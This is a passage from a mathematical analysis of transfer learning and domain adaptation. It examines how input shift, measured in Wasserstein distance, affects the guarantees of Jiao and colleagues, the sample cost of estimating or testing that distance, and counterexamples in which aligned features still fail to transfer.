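An input shift of size ω can move the learned features by at most K₁·ω, where K₁ is the norm cap. Jiao and colleagues set the shift tolerance ω so that this bound has the same order as the upstream error. The tolerance therefore depends on how fast K₁ grows with n.

### A tolerance of one over the square root of n

For β ≤ 2, the cap is K₁ = n^((d+1)/(2(d+1+β))) and the upstream error is n^(−β/(2(d+1+β))). Setting K₁·ω equal to the upstream error and dividing by K₁ gives

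ω = n^(−(β + d + 1)/(2(d+1+β))) = n^(−1/2).

The dimension and the smoothness cancel because the sampling error of upstream training is K₁/√n, and a shift of 1/√n adds a term of the same size. Any larger shift would dominate the bound.

For β > 2, Jiao and colleagues use the smaller cap K₁ = n^((d+1)/(2d+3β)). The upstream error is n^(−β/(2d+3β)), so the same division gives

ω = n^(−(d+1+β)/(2d+3β)).

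The exponent is 1/2 at β = 2 and falls towards 1/3 as β grows, so the shift can be larger when the true function is smoother. With d = 10, β = 20 and a million upstream samples, K₁ is about 6.7, the upstream error is about 0.03 and ω is about 0.005.

In the earlier example with d = 10, β = 1 and a million samples, ω is 0.001. If all ten coordinates rise by the same amount, each may rise by only 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest change an 8-bit sensor can record on that scale is 0.004, more than ten times as large.

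These figures leave out constants, as does assumption A8, which gives the order of ω but not its value. Even with an exact measurement of W1, we could not tell whether a particular pair of distributions satisfies the assumption.

### A shift that stays the same size

Collecting more photographs does not shrink the difference between photographs and tumour scans. Suppose W1 stays at 0.01 while n grows, again with d = 10 and β = 1.

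| Upstream samples n | Tolerance ω | Norm cap K₁ | Upstream error | Shift term K₁ · 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 562 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 10⁹ | 0.00003 | 13,000 | 0.42 | 130 |

Adding upstream data lowers the upstream error slightly but raises the shift term much faster, so the total bound gets worse. This happens because K₁ is chosen to grow with n without accounting for the shift, which a larger K₁ amplifies.

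Someone who knows the shift ω₀ in advance can choose a different cap K. With unlimited upstream data, the sampling error K/√n vanishes. For β ≤ 2, the approximation error K^(−β/(d+1)) and the shift term K·ω₀ are equal when

K = ω₀^(−(d+1)/(d+1+β)),

and their common value is ω₀^(β/(d+1+β)). For ω₀ = 0.01, this gives K ≈ 68 and a floor of about 0.68, below which no amount of upstream data can bring the bound. Jiao and colleagues do not state this floor. It follows from the terms in their proof, provided that A9, their assumption linking features to labels, still holds for features this far from the true ones.

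The numbers match the first row of the table because the sampling error equals the shift term when n = 1/ω₀². For a shift of 0.01, ten thousand samples therefore reach the floor, up to a constant factor, and a billion more would reduce the error almost no further. Halving the floor requires a shift 4,096 times smaller. Greater smoothness helps much more. With β = 20, the floor for a shift of 0.01 is about 0.05.

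### Loose bounds and steep networks

A floor in an upper bound does not prove that real networks stop improving. The term K₁·ω₀ is the most that the shift could move the features of any network under the cap, and the trained network may be far less steep. If it equals a true representation with Lipschitz constant 1, a shift of 0.01 moves the features by at most 0.01, whatever n is. Features in the unit cube [0,1]^r also cannot move farther than √r, so for a single feature, a shift term of 5.6 or 130 is vacuous.

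The harm is possible, though. In example A, the translation by δ, with δ = 0.01 and h*(x) = x, a network with K₁ = 562 could equal x up to 1 and then rise with slope 562. As with min(x, 1), upstream training cannot rule this network out. Downstream, 1% of the inputs lie above 1, and the average error of the feature is about 562·δ²/2, or 0.028. This is almost three times the shift but only 1/200 of the bound.

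The error can be larger for other distributions. Suppose the upstream inputs sit at multiples of 0.02 and the downstream inputs sit halfway between them. W1 is again 0.01, but now none of the downstream inputs appear upstream. A network that zigzags between the upstream points could be wrong by 5.6 on every downstream input if nothing limited its outputs. The bound has to cover such networks because they satisfy the norm cap, even if training never produces one.

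### Estimating W1 from samples

Choosing K to suit the shift requires knowing the shift, but in practice we have only samples from P and Q. The obvious estimate is the W1 distance between the two samples, called the plug-in estimate, but it is badly biased in high dimensions.

Suppose P and Q are both uniform on [0,1]¹⁰ and each sample has a million inputs. Balls of radius 0.21 around the upstream inputs fill less than half of the cube, so on average more than half of the downstream inputs lie farther than 0.21 from every upstream input. Any transport plan moves their mass at least that far. The estimated distance therefore averages more than 0.1, although the true distance is zero and the tolerance is 0.001.

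For d > 2, the plug-in error falls at the rate n^(−1/d), which is also the order of the gaps between n points in d dimensions. *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (Liang, 2019) traces this rate to a 1969 result by Dudley, which holds even for uniform distributions. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the error for finite samples in every dimension, along with the probability of large deviations. The error is of order n^(−1/2) in one dimension, with an extra logarithmic factor in two.

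If we ignore constants, reaching an error of 0.001 in ten dimensions takes 10³⁰ samples, since (10³⁰)^(−1/10) = 0.001. The argument with balls, which includes its constants, shows that more than 10²⁶ are needed.

Changing the estimator hardly helps. *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) gives lower bounds on the error of any method that estimates the distribution itself. Liang proved that estimating W1 alone is not much easier, even though a single number is often much easier to estimate than a whole distribution. Without further assumptions on the distributions, no estimator improves on n^(−1/d) by more than a logarithmic factor. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, independently proved a slightly stronger lower bound of order (n log n)^(−1/d). Under that bound, an error of 0.001 still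 requires about 10²⁸ samples. Both results describe the worst case, so every estimator errs this much on some pair of distributions but may do better on others.

If the samples differ in size, the smaller one determines the rate. With m = 1,000 downstream inputs in ten dimensions, m^(−1/10) is about 0.5. Estimating the distance doesn't require labels, so unlabelled deployment inputs can enlarge the downstream sample.

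More data also make A8 harder to check, because the tolerance shrinks as n^(−1/2) while the estimation error shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, the error is about 250 times the tolerance with a million samples on each side and about 4,000 times with a billion.

### Detecting a difference without measuring it

A two-sample test only checks whether P and Q are the same distribution, which takes fewer samples than estimating the distance between them. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy*, worked out how large W1 must be before a test can reliably detect it. Their test divides the input space into cells at several scales and compares how often inputs fall into each cell.

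Suppose inputs fall into a million cells, and the gap between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their cell probabilities. Ignoring constant factors, estimating all the probabilities to within a total error of 0.5 takes about 4 million samples, but detecting a gap of 0.5 from a known uniform distribution takes only about 4,000. Detection works even though almost every cell is empty, because an uneven distribution puts two inputs in the same cell more often than a uniform one does. If both distributions are unknown, the test needs about 25,000 samples from each.

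To translate this into W1, let the cells have side s, so that there are about k = s^(−d) of them. Moving mass to a neighbouring cell costs about s per unit, and differences within a cell, which the counts cannot reveal, cost at most about s. The smallest visible W1 is therefore of order s at the finest scale where the counts are still informative, meaning that their total error is of order 1:

- For estimation, the total error in the counts is √(k/n), which gives s = n^(−1/d).
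- For a test between two samples, the smallest detectable difference is √k/n^(3/4), which gives s = n^(−3/(2d)).
- For a test against a known distribution, it is k^(1/4)/√n, which gives s = n^(−2/d).

In low dimensions, coarser cells dominate and both tests have a rate of n^(−1/2). Lee and colleagues proved that no test has a better rate. The only logarithmic gap is in four dimensions with a known reference distribution, where they showed that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

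The table gives the number of samples needed to resolve a W1 of 0.001, without constants.

| Dimension d | Estimating W1 | Testing two samples | Testing against a known distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ |

The choice of test statistic affects how small a shift a test is guaranteed to detect. A permutation test pools the samples, reshuffles which inputs belong to which sample, and checks whether the distance between the original samples is unusually large. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) analyses this test with the plug-in W1 as its distance. The test's guarantee depends on how fast the plug-in error falls, so in ten dimensions its rate is n^(−1/10), compared with n^(−3/20) for the cell counts.

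All these rates require bounded inputs or thin tails. Suppose one input in a hundred million moves by a distance of 100,000. W1 is then 0.001, but a million samples have only a 1% chance of containing such an input. Lee and colleagues use this construction to prove that no test works for all distributions on an unbounded space. If the probability of large inputs falls exponentially with their size, the same rates hold up to logarithmic factors. Jiao and colleagues assume inputs in the unit cube, which avoids the problem.

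Testing for shift is possible even when the data are confidential, such as a hospital's scans. The tests of Lee and colleagues satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the probability of each outcome. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values give more privacy. In ten dimensions, privacy worsens the two-sample rate only if ε is below about n^(−1/2), which is 0.001 when n is a million samples.

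Testing whether P and Q differ does not settle whether A8 holds. If the test rejects, P and Q differ, which A8 allows. Failing to reject with a million samples in ten dimensions is evidence only against shifts above about 0.13. To check A8, we would need to test whether W1 is below a threshold, which is harder. If such a test worked at every threshold, we could estimate W1 by searching over thresholds, so the limits on estimating W1 would apply to the test too.

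### Inputs with fewer effective dimensions

The exponent 1/d is pessimistic if the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space. Pictures of one rigid object, for example, might depend on three numbers, such as two camera angles and the brightness of a lamp. They then lie on a three-dimensional surface, however many pixels they have, and the plug-in error falls as n^(−1/3). This rate holds even if the upstream and downstream inputs lie on different three-dimensional surfaces, because by the triangle inequality the error is at most the sum of the two samples' errors.

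Real images also contain noise, which fills the remaining dimensions. Weed and Bach showed in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) that the convergence rate for a single distribution can change radically as the number of samples grows. With noise of size 0.01, the three-dimensional rate would apply until the error fell to about 0.01, which takes a million samples. After that, the noise would slow convergence. Even without noise, a billion samples would only reduce the error to 0.001, while the tolerance for a billion upstream samples is 0.00003. A low intrinsic dimension therefore brings the error closer to the tolerance, but the error shrinks as fast as the tolerance only in dimension one or, up to logarithms, two.

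Alternatively, the inputs may be high-dimensional while the shift is not. Niles-Weed and Rigollet study pairs of distributions that differ only within an unknown k-dimensional subspace, with the remaining part of the input independent of it and unchanged. A device with ten independent sensors, one of which drifts, is an example with k = 1. They compute W1 between the samples after projecting them onto each k-dimensional subspace and take the largest value. For k > 2, the error is of order

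n^(−1/k) + √(d·log n/n).

For k = 1, the first term becomes n^(−1/2). In ten dimensions, an error of 0.001 then requires about 200 million samples instead of 10³⁰. However, searching over subspaces is computationally difficult. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that any algorithm that accesses the data only through approximate averages needs exponentially many queries in d, and they conjecture that no efficient algorithm avoids the high-dimensional rate.

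Smooth densities also reduce the number of samples needed. If both densities have s bounded derivatives, Liang's rate is n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)), again up to a logarithmic factor. In ten dimensions, an error of 0.001 takes about 10¹⁸ samples for s = 1 and 150 million for s = 10. The estimator has to smooth the samples first, because the plug-in estimate treats each one as an isolated point and does not benefit from smoothness. This assumption also conflicts with the previous one, because inputs on a low-dimensional surface have no density in the full space.

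### Sliced distances

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto a random line through the origin, computes W1 on the line, and averages over all directions. Computing W1 on a line only requires sorting the samples. *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures* (2026) gives a running time of order n log n for n samples, compared with n³ log n at best for ordinary W1. The max-sliced distance uses the largest W1 over all directions instead of the average.

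*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) proves that, for bounded inputs, a permutation test can detect sliced Wasserstein distances of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension, where n is the sample size, and that no test has a better rate. The theorem uses a number of random directions proportional to n, which raises the running time to about n² log n.

The test detects simple shifts well. If all inputs move by δ in the same direction, the max-sliced distance and W1 both equal δ. In ten dimensions, the sliced distance is only about 0.26δ, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the movement. Detecting a translation of 0.001 with the sliced distance therefore takes about 15 million samples, ignoring constants.

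A transfer guarantee needs a small sliced distance to imply a small W1. Projection never increases distances, so the sliced distance is at most W1, but W1 can be much larger. Carlier, Figalli, Mérigot and Wang proved in 2025 that on a bounded set W1 is at most a constant times the sliced distance to the power 1/d, and that this exponent is the best possible for d ≥ 3. For the max-sliced distance, the best exponent is 2/(d+2). Bobkov and Götze proved the bound with this exponent, and Niles-Weed and Shkrob later proved in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) that no larger exponent works.

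In ten dimensions, certifying that W1 is at most 0.001 therefore requires a sliced distance of at most 10⁻³⁰ or a max-sliced distance of at most 10⁻¹⁸. If n samples estimate these distances to within n^(−1/2), reaching that precision takes 10⁶⁰ and 10³⁶ samples respectively, both more than estimating W1 directly would take.

Niles-Weed and Shkrob build their worst case from many thin discs facing in different directions. P and Q differ only in how they spread mass across the thickness of each disc. A projection shows this difference clearly only if its line is nearly perpendicular to the disc, so each line shows it clearly for almost none of the discs. It is unclear how often real shifts look like this, but a sliced test cannot rule out such shifts.

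The comparison is much better for some discrete distributions. Suppose one distribution consists of N separate points and an optimal plan matches each input from the other distribution to its nearest point, as happens, for example, when noise moves each point by less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour. Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that W1 is then at most C·√d·κ times the sliced distance, where C is a universal constant and κ is at most N. κ can be far below N if the points are well spread, but the nearly linear dependence on κ is unavoidable. The bound is therefore useful for a few prototype inputs but may not be for a million training images.

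Some guarantees can use the max-sliced distance directly. In a network with one hidden layer, hidden unit i computes max(w_i·x + b_i, 0), which depends on the input x only through its projection onto w_i. If the output weights are a_i, a shift changes the mean output by at most Σ|a_i|·‖w_i‖ times the max-sliced distance. The same argument does not apply to the theorem of Jiao and colleagues, where the networks are deeper and the proof depends on the whole distribution of the features.

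### Sinkhorn distances

The entropic, or Sinkhorn, distance changes the transport problem by rewarding plans that spread mass out. It minimises

E‖X − Y‖ + ε·KL(plan ‖ independent pairing)

over all transport plans, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ε here sets the strength of the penalty. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this for two samples by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table of weights, which is much faster than exact transport for moderate ε.

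Faster computation does not remove the sampling error. With n inputs in each sample, the divergence of a plan is at most log n, so the average distance under the entropic plan lies between the sample W1 and the sample W1 plus ε·log n. In the example with two uniform samples in ten dimensions, this average is therefore still above 0.1. With a million inputs in each sample, keeping the added error below 0.0001 requires ε below about 0.000007, and the algorithm converges slowly for such small values.

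A larger ε blurs fine detail but makes the entropic cost easier to estimate from samples. For fixed ε, the sampling error falls as n^(−1/2), but its constant grows rapidly as ε shrinks. Because the divergence is never negative, the full entropic cost is an upper bound on W1, and a Lipschitz guarantee can use it. However, for continuous distributions this cost stays above zero even when P and Q are identical. Subtracting the average of the P-to-P and Q-to-Q costs removes this offset, but the result is no longer an upper bound on W1.

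### Measuring the shift in the features

Jiao and colleagues bound the movement of the learned features by K₁·ω, but an analyst with a trained network can measure the features directly. In their theory h*(P) is the uniform distribution U, so if h* has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality gives

W1(ĥ(Q), h*(Q)) ≤ W1(ĥ(Q), U) + L·W1(P, Q).

The left side is the distance that Lemma 9 has to control. The first term on the right compares the learned features of downstream inputs with a known distribution, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. The second term contains the Lipschitz constant of the true representation, which does not grow with n. For L = 1, a shift of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the bound, whereas K₁·ω₀ added 5.6 for a million samples.

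This version avoids the floor of 0.68 whenever the measured term is small. It also relaxes the condition on the inputs, because L·W1 only has to be of the same order as the upstream error. In the example with d = 10 and β = 1, that is about 0.56 instead of 0.001. Jiao and colleagues do not prove this version, and it still needs A9 to connect the features to the labels. It can be applied only after training, when the network and some downstream inputs are available, so it cannot guarantee in advance that transfer will succeed.

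Whether the first term can be measured depends on the number of features. With three features and 1,000 downstream inputs, the plug-in error is about 1,000^(−1/3), or 0.1. But Jiao and colleagues use 1,024 features in their image experiments and 512 for predicting tool wear, because accuracy on the new task rose and then fell as they added features. At the rate for 1,024 dimensions, halving the error takes 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, times as many inputs. A sliced test still works with that many features, but it can only detect that they are no longer uniform, not measure their W1 distance from U, which the inequality requires.

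## What similar inputs do not guarantee

Transfer can fail even when the upstream and downstream inputs have the same distribution, so that W1 between them is zero. The learned features may have the right distribution but assign the wrong value to each input, or the labels may depend on the inputs differently downstream.

### Different features with the same distribution

Let u = h*(x) be the only true feature, uniform on [0,1]. The features 1 − u and 2u mod 1, which runs from 0 to 1 twice as u goes from 0 to 1, are also uniform, so their distributions are at W1 distance zero from that of u. But on the same input, 1 − u differs from u by 1/2 on average, and 2u mod 1 differs from u by 1/4 on average.

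The larger difference is easier to repair. An affine head, which has a weight and a constant, can turn 1 − u back into u. It cannot recover u from v = 2u mod 1, because the same v comes from two equally likely values of u, v/2 and v/2 + 1/2. The best prediction, even for a nonlinear head, is v/2 + 1/4, which is always off by 1/4.

A limit on steepness rules out 2u mod 1, which jumps at u = 1/2, but still allows the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Its output is uniform, like u, and a small network can compute it as 2u − 4·max(u − 1/2, 0). The output has no linear correlation with u, so an affine head on it predicts u no better than a constant does.

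| Learned feature | W1 to the distribution of u | Average distance from u | Squared error of the best affine head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − u | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2u mod 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Tent of u | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| A constant, for comparison | 1/4 or more | 1/4 or more | 1/12 |

The heads used by Jiao and colleagues have no constant term. In partial transfer, the extra function q can supply one. Complete transfer has no q, so if the label is u and the feature is 1 − u, the best head has a squared error of 1/4.

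### Testing A5, A9 and A11

Three assumptions of Jiao and colleagues exclude such features. A11 bounds the average distance between ĥ(x) and h*(x) on downstream inputs by a constant times the W1 distance between their distributions, and A5 is the same condition on upstream inputs. For each of the three uniform features in the table, the average distance is positive and the W1 distance is zero, so no constant satisfies the bound. But A5 and A11 concern only the representation that training returns, so they can hold if training never returns such a feature.

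A9 is more demanding because it covers every network in the class whose features have nearly the right distribution. It fails if the class contains 1 − h*, and the class always contains a close approximation to 1 − h*. Theorem 1 relies on some network g that approximates h* to within the upstream error. Flipping the signs of g's last-layer weights and adjusting that layer's constant gives 1 − g, which satisfies the same norm cap because the cap does not include the constant. If the label is u, the right side of A9 for 1 − g goes to zero as n grows while the left side stays near 1/2, so no fixed c is large enough. With several features and noisy labels, reversing any one feature that the downstream head uses has the same effect. As stated, A9 can therefore hold for large n only when the downstream head does not use the upstream features, which means there is no transfer.

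Every part of the guarantee depends on these assumptions except Theorem 1 and the term in m in Theorem 3. Theorem 2, which shows that the fitted upstream heads approach the true ones, requires A5. The upstream term in Theorem 3 requires A9, and Theorem 4 requires A11.

Jiao and colleagues describe a condition from *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as similar to A9 but "more stringent". The condition requires the features of inputs with a given label to have the same distribution at every stage. It compares one representation across two stages, whereas A9 compares two representations at one stage. It is not stronger than A9, because if the upstream and downstream data have identical distributions, every representation satisfies it, including 1 − h*, but A9 still fails.

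### What the upstream labels add

The upstream loss also contains a squared prediction error, which the proof of Theorem 3 never uses. The noise has mean zero, so the excess of this error over its true value is

E(F_s*·h*(x) − F̂_s·ĥ(x))²,

where F_s* is the true head of domain s and F̂_s is the fitted one. Theorem 1 implies that this term is at most of the order of the upstream error. Lemma 7, which extracts the bound on the feature distribution from Theorem 1, drops the term. Its inequality stays true, because the term is never negative, but the proof loses its only evidence that ĥ gives the right value to each input. If an upstream label is u, the tent of u has an excess error of at least 1/12 upstream, so a learner with enough data would reject it.

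The discarded term can replace A9 when all upstream domains have the same input distribution. Suppose the downstream head is a linear combination of upstream heads, F_T = Σ c_s F_s*, and we apply the same combination of fitted heads, Σ c_s F̂_s, to the learned features. The error at x is then the sum of the upstream errors at x, each multiplied by c_s, so the mean squared error is at most (Σ c_s²) times the sum of the domains' mean squared errors. With two domains, c = (1, 1) and a mean squared error of 0.01 in each, the bound is 0.04.

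This bound holds for upstream inputs, and A8, which limits the input shift, extends it to downstream inputs. The functions involved are all bounded, with Lipschitz constants at most of order K₁, so the shift adds at most a constant times K₁·ω, which is again of the order of the upstream error. The function q cancels because the comparison is input by input. For squared loss, this gives the upstream term of Theorem 3 without A9. Jiao and colleagues do not prove this version, which replaces their assumption about features with the task diversity assumption of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

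The argument fails if the upstream domains have different inputs, as photos and sketches do. Suppose the true features u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform in both domains, and the label is u₁ for photos and u₂ for sketches. A representation could return u₁ and u₂ for sketches but u₁ and 1 − u₂ for photos. The photo head gives the second feature zero weight, so reversing that feature doesn't change the photo loss. The representation's features are still uniform and independent of the domain, and every term of the upstream loss is the same as for h*.

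Downstream, let the inputs be the same even mixture of photos and sketches, so W1(P, Q) = 0, and let the label be u₂ for both. A single affine head has to fit u₂ on sketches and 1 − u₂ on photos, and the best it can do is always predict 1/2. Its squared error is then 1/12, compared with zero for h*. This happens even though the upstream heads cover both directions and the inputs have not shifted, because no upstream label depends on u₂ for photos. Sparse heads, which let a domain ignore some of the features, make such gaps more likely.

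The experiments of Jiao and colleagues also have few heads compared with the number of features. On PACS, three upstream styles with seven classes each give at most 21 weight vectors for 1,024 features. For tool wear, two upstream domains give two weight vectors for 512 features. So few vectors cannot identify every feature separately, but they can be enough if the downstream task needs the same combinations of features, as it may when the classes stay the same.

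### The cancelled term in Lemma 9

The proof of Lemma 9 cannot just drop q from both predictions, because adding the same term to two variables can change the W1 distance between them. For example, the distance between u and 1 − u is zero, but adding u to each gives 2u and 1, whose distance is 1/2.

The problem remains even when q is independent of h*, as it must be in the model. Let u and v be independent and uniform, with h* = u, q = v and the label u + v. Suppose the learned feature is v. Among inputs with a given label, u and v have the same distribution, since swapping them leaves the sum unchanged. This feature therefore satisfies the inequality in A9 with zero on both sides, and by the proof's reasoning, using it adds no error. But the prediction is 2v when it should be u + v, and the average error is 1/3.

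Refitting can correct this if u depends on at most d* linear combinations of the input coordinates, because the learner can then take v from the representation and learn u through q. If u = max(x₁, x₂)² for independent uniform x₁ and x₂, then u is uniform but is not a function of any single linear combination, so an error remains when d* = 1. Upstream labels that depend on u would rule out the wrong feature before refitting, which is another reason to keep the regression term.

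### Labels that no input can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that see labelled upstream examples and unlabelled downstream inputs. Two conditions seem natural for success. The upstream and downstream inputs should be close, and some classifier in the chosen class should have low error on both. The paper proves that covariate shift together with only one of these conditions does not guarantee success for any algorithm. It measures closeness by the largest difference in probability over regions where two classifiers in the class can disagree, rather than by W1. For classifiers with one threshold on a line, these regions are intervals.

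In one of their examples, upstream inputs lie at odd multiples of a small spacing and are all labelled 0, while downstream inputs lie at even multiples and are all labelled 1. No input occurs at both stages, so a single labelling rule fits both, as covariate shift requires. With a spacing of 0.01 on [0,1], W1 is 0.01 and every interval has nearly the same probability at both stages. The classifiers output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, so any classifier that is perfect upstream is wrong on at least 50 of the 51 downstream inputs.

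A better algorithm would not help, because the learner could not distinguish this case from one in which the downstream labels were also 0. It would see the same labelled examples and unlabelled inputs in both cases, so it would return the same classifier. That classifier's downstream errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case the error is 1/2 or more. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the general form of the result, in which the error exceeds 1/2 with a probability above 1/2. The two stages can also share some inputs. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability at each stage does not change the outcome, because a finite sample will rarely contain them.

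The second theorem covers the opposite case, where a good joint classifier exists but the inputs are far apart. Suppose all upstream inputs are at one point, all downstream inputs are at another, and the class contains every labelling of the two points. Then some classifier is perfect at both stages, but the upstream labels provide no information about the correct downstream label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that making the input distributions look alike cannot create labels where the upstream data had none.

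A smoothness condition rules out the first example. A rule that alternates between 0 and 1 at a spacing of 0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. With W1 = 0.01, the product L·W1 is at least 1, so the bound for a fixed predictor permits complete failure. If the true function had Lipschitz constant 1, the same shift could change the average label by at most 0.01. Guarantees based on W1 are consistent with the impossibility theorems because they add a smoothness condition that the theorems do not assume.

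Even under much stronger conditions, a learner can need a large number of samples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume a close relation between the stages and a small class that contains a perfect downstream classifier. The total number of samples a learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those samples can be unlabelled downstream inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the number of labelled upstream examples depends only on the complexity of the class.

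### How much change the downstream fit can absorb

None of these theorems applies once the learner has downstream labels. In the example with alternating inputs, one downstream label distinguishes the two cases. Jiao and colleagues use m such labels to fit the head and q. If the upstream label is u and the downstream label is 1 − u, a weight of −1 and a constant account for the reversal. If the downstream label is u + v, with v independent of u, q accounts for v.

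The model does not cover a nonlinear change in how the labels depend on u. Suppose the downstream label is the tent of u. The head can supply only a multiple of u, and the remainder still varies with u, so q cannot supply it under the model. In practice, the algorithm only penalises dependence between q and the learned features. The fitted q can therefore still learn the tent from the raw input, but the penalty is larger and the theorem's conditions no longer hold. The variant with a nonlinear head covers this case directly.

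### Aligning features during training

Downstream labels are often unavailable during training while downstream inputs are plentiful. Shen and colleagues use those inputs to make the features of the two stages alike. Their method trains three networks. A feature extractor f maps inputs to features, a classifier predicts upstream labels from the features, and a critic w estimates W1 between upstream and downstream features by maximising

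E w(f(X)) − E w(f(Y)), with X ~ P and Y ~ Q.

This is the dual form of W1, so the critic should have Lipschitz constant 1. A penalty on (‖∇w‖ − 1)² encourages this at the observed features and at random points on the lines between upstream and downstream features. For each batch, the algorithm first updates the critic several times. It then updates the classifier to lower the upstream classification loss, and the extractor to lower the sum of that loss and the estimated distance.

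Instead of a critic, an earlier approach uses a classifier that predicts which stage a feature came from. When that classifier becomes perfect, its gradient vanishes and the extractor stops learning. W1 still has a useful gradient in this case because it measures how far apart the features are, not just whether they differ.

The upstream classification loss keeps the features from collapsing to a constant, but no term in the objective depends on the labels of downstream inputs. The method reduces the W1 term in Shen and colleagues' bound, but the bound's joint error term, λ, may grow unobserved.

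### Alignment that reverses the labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which perfectly aligned features fail to transfer. Upstream inputs are uniform on [−1,0] and have label 1 above −1/2. Downstream inputs are uniform on [1,2] and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect at both stages. The feature is x + 1 upstream and x − 1 downstream, so features are uniform on [0,1] at both stages. But label 1 belongs to features above 1/2 upstream and below 1/2 downstream. For each feature value, any classifier on these features is therefore wrong at exactly one stage, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no error upstream has 100% error downstream.

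Limiting how steep the feature can be would not exclude this representation. No inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the feature can drop from 1 to 0 there with slope −1 and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The failure is possible because the inputs of the two stages are a distance of 2 apart. If the inputs were close and the true labels changed slowly, a feature with Lipschitz constant 1 would give nearly the same value to paired inputs with nearly the same label. Alignment is therefore least dangerous when the inputs are already similar and it is little needed.

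Zhao and colleagues also proved that the downstream error is at most the sum of the upstream error, a distance between the input distributions, and the average difference between the two labelling rules. Under covariate shift the last term is zero for the raw inputs, but it may be large for the features, and in the example it rises to 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) traces such losses to non-invertible representations, which map different inputs to the same features. In the example, x and x + 2 share a feature but have opposite labels.

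This can happen even when the inputs of the two stages overlap completely. In example B, the density changes from uniform on [0, 1] upstream to 2x downstream. The feature z = |x − 1/2| is uniform on [0, 1/2] at both stages, because the density rises at 1/2 + z by as much as it falls at 1/2 − z. If the label is 1 for x above 1/2, an input with feature z has label 1 with probability 1/2 upstream and 1/2 + z downstream, so covariate shift holds for the input but not for the feature.

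### When label frequencies differ

In the example with reversed labels, half of the inputs have label 1 at each stage. If the label frequencies differ and the feature distributions are perfectly aligned, any classifier shared by the two stages must make errors. For example, if 50% of upstream inputs and 90% of downstream inputs have label 1, the classifier still predicts label 1 equally often at both stages, because the feature distributions are identical. Its error rate at each stage is at least the gap between the predicted and true shares of label 1, so the two error rates add up to at least 40%. A classifier with no upstream error is therefore wrong on at least 40% of downstream inputs.

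Zhao and colleagues proved a bound of this kind that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of a symmetric and bounded relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If D_Y is the distance between the label distributions, D_Z is that between the feature distributions, and D_Y is at least D_Z, then

upstream error + downstream error ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

The proof uses the fact that applying a classifier to two input distributions cannot increase the distance between them. The two stages' predictions are therefore at most D_Z apart, and at each stage the distance between predicted and true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. The triangle inequality gives the bound. In the example with 50% and 90% positives, the bound is about 7%, much less than the 40% from counting positives. In the paper's own example with reversed labels, the bound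 is zero because the label frequencies there are equal, as the paper notes.

A similar bound holds in terms of W1. If the head outputs a score between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant K, and the features of the two stages are at W1 distance w, the average score changes by at most K·w. In the example, the average absolute errors then add up to at least 0.4 − K·w, which is 0.3 for K = 2 and w = 0.05. Aligning the features more closely raises this lower bound, which reaches 0.4 when w is zero.

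To see whether this happens in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained an alignment method on three sets of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) with different label frequencies. Instead of W1, the method used a classifier trained to distinguish upstream from downstream inputs. In four transfer tasks, downstream accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while upstream accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not separate the effect of label frequencies from other effects of long training, such as features losing information about the downstream labels.

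Jiao and colleagues also align features across the upstream domains, but the lower bound does not apply directly to their method, because each domain and the downstream task have separate heads. These heads can predict different shares of positives from identical features, but training them requires labels from every domain, which the alignment methods do not need.

### Matching features within each label

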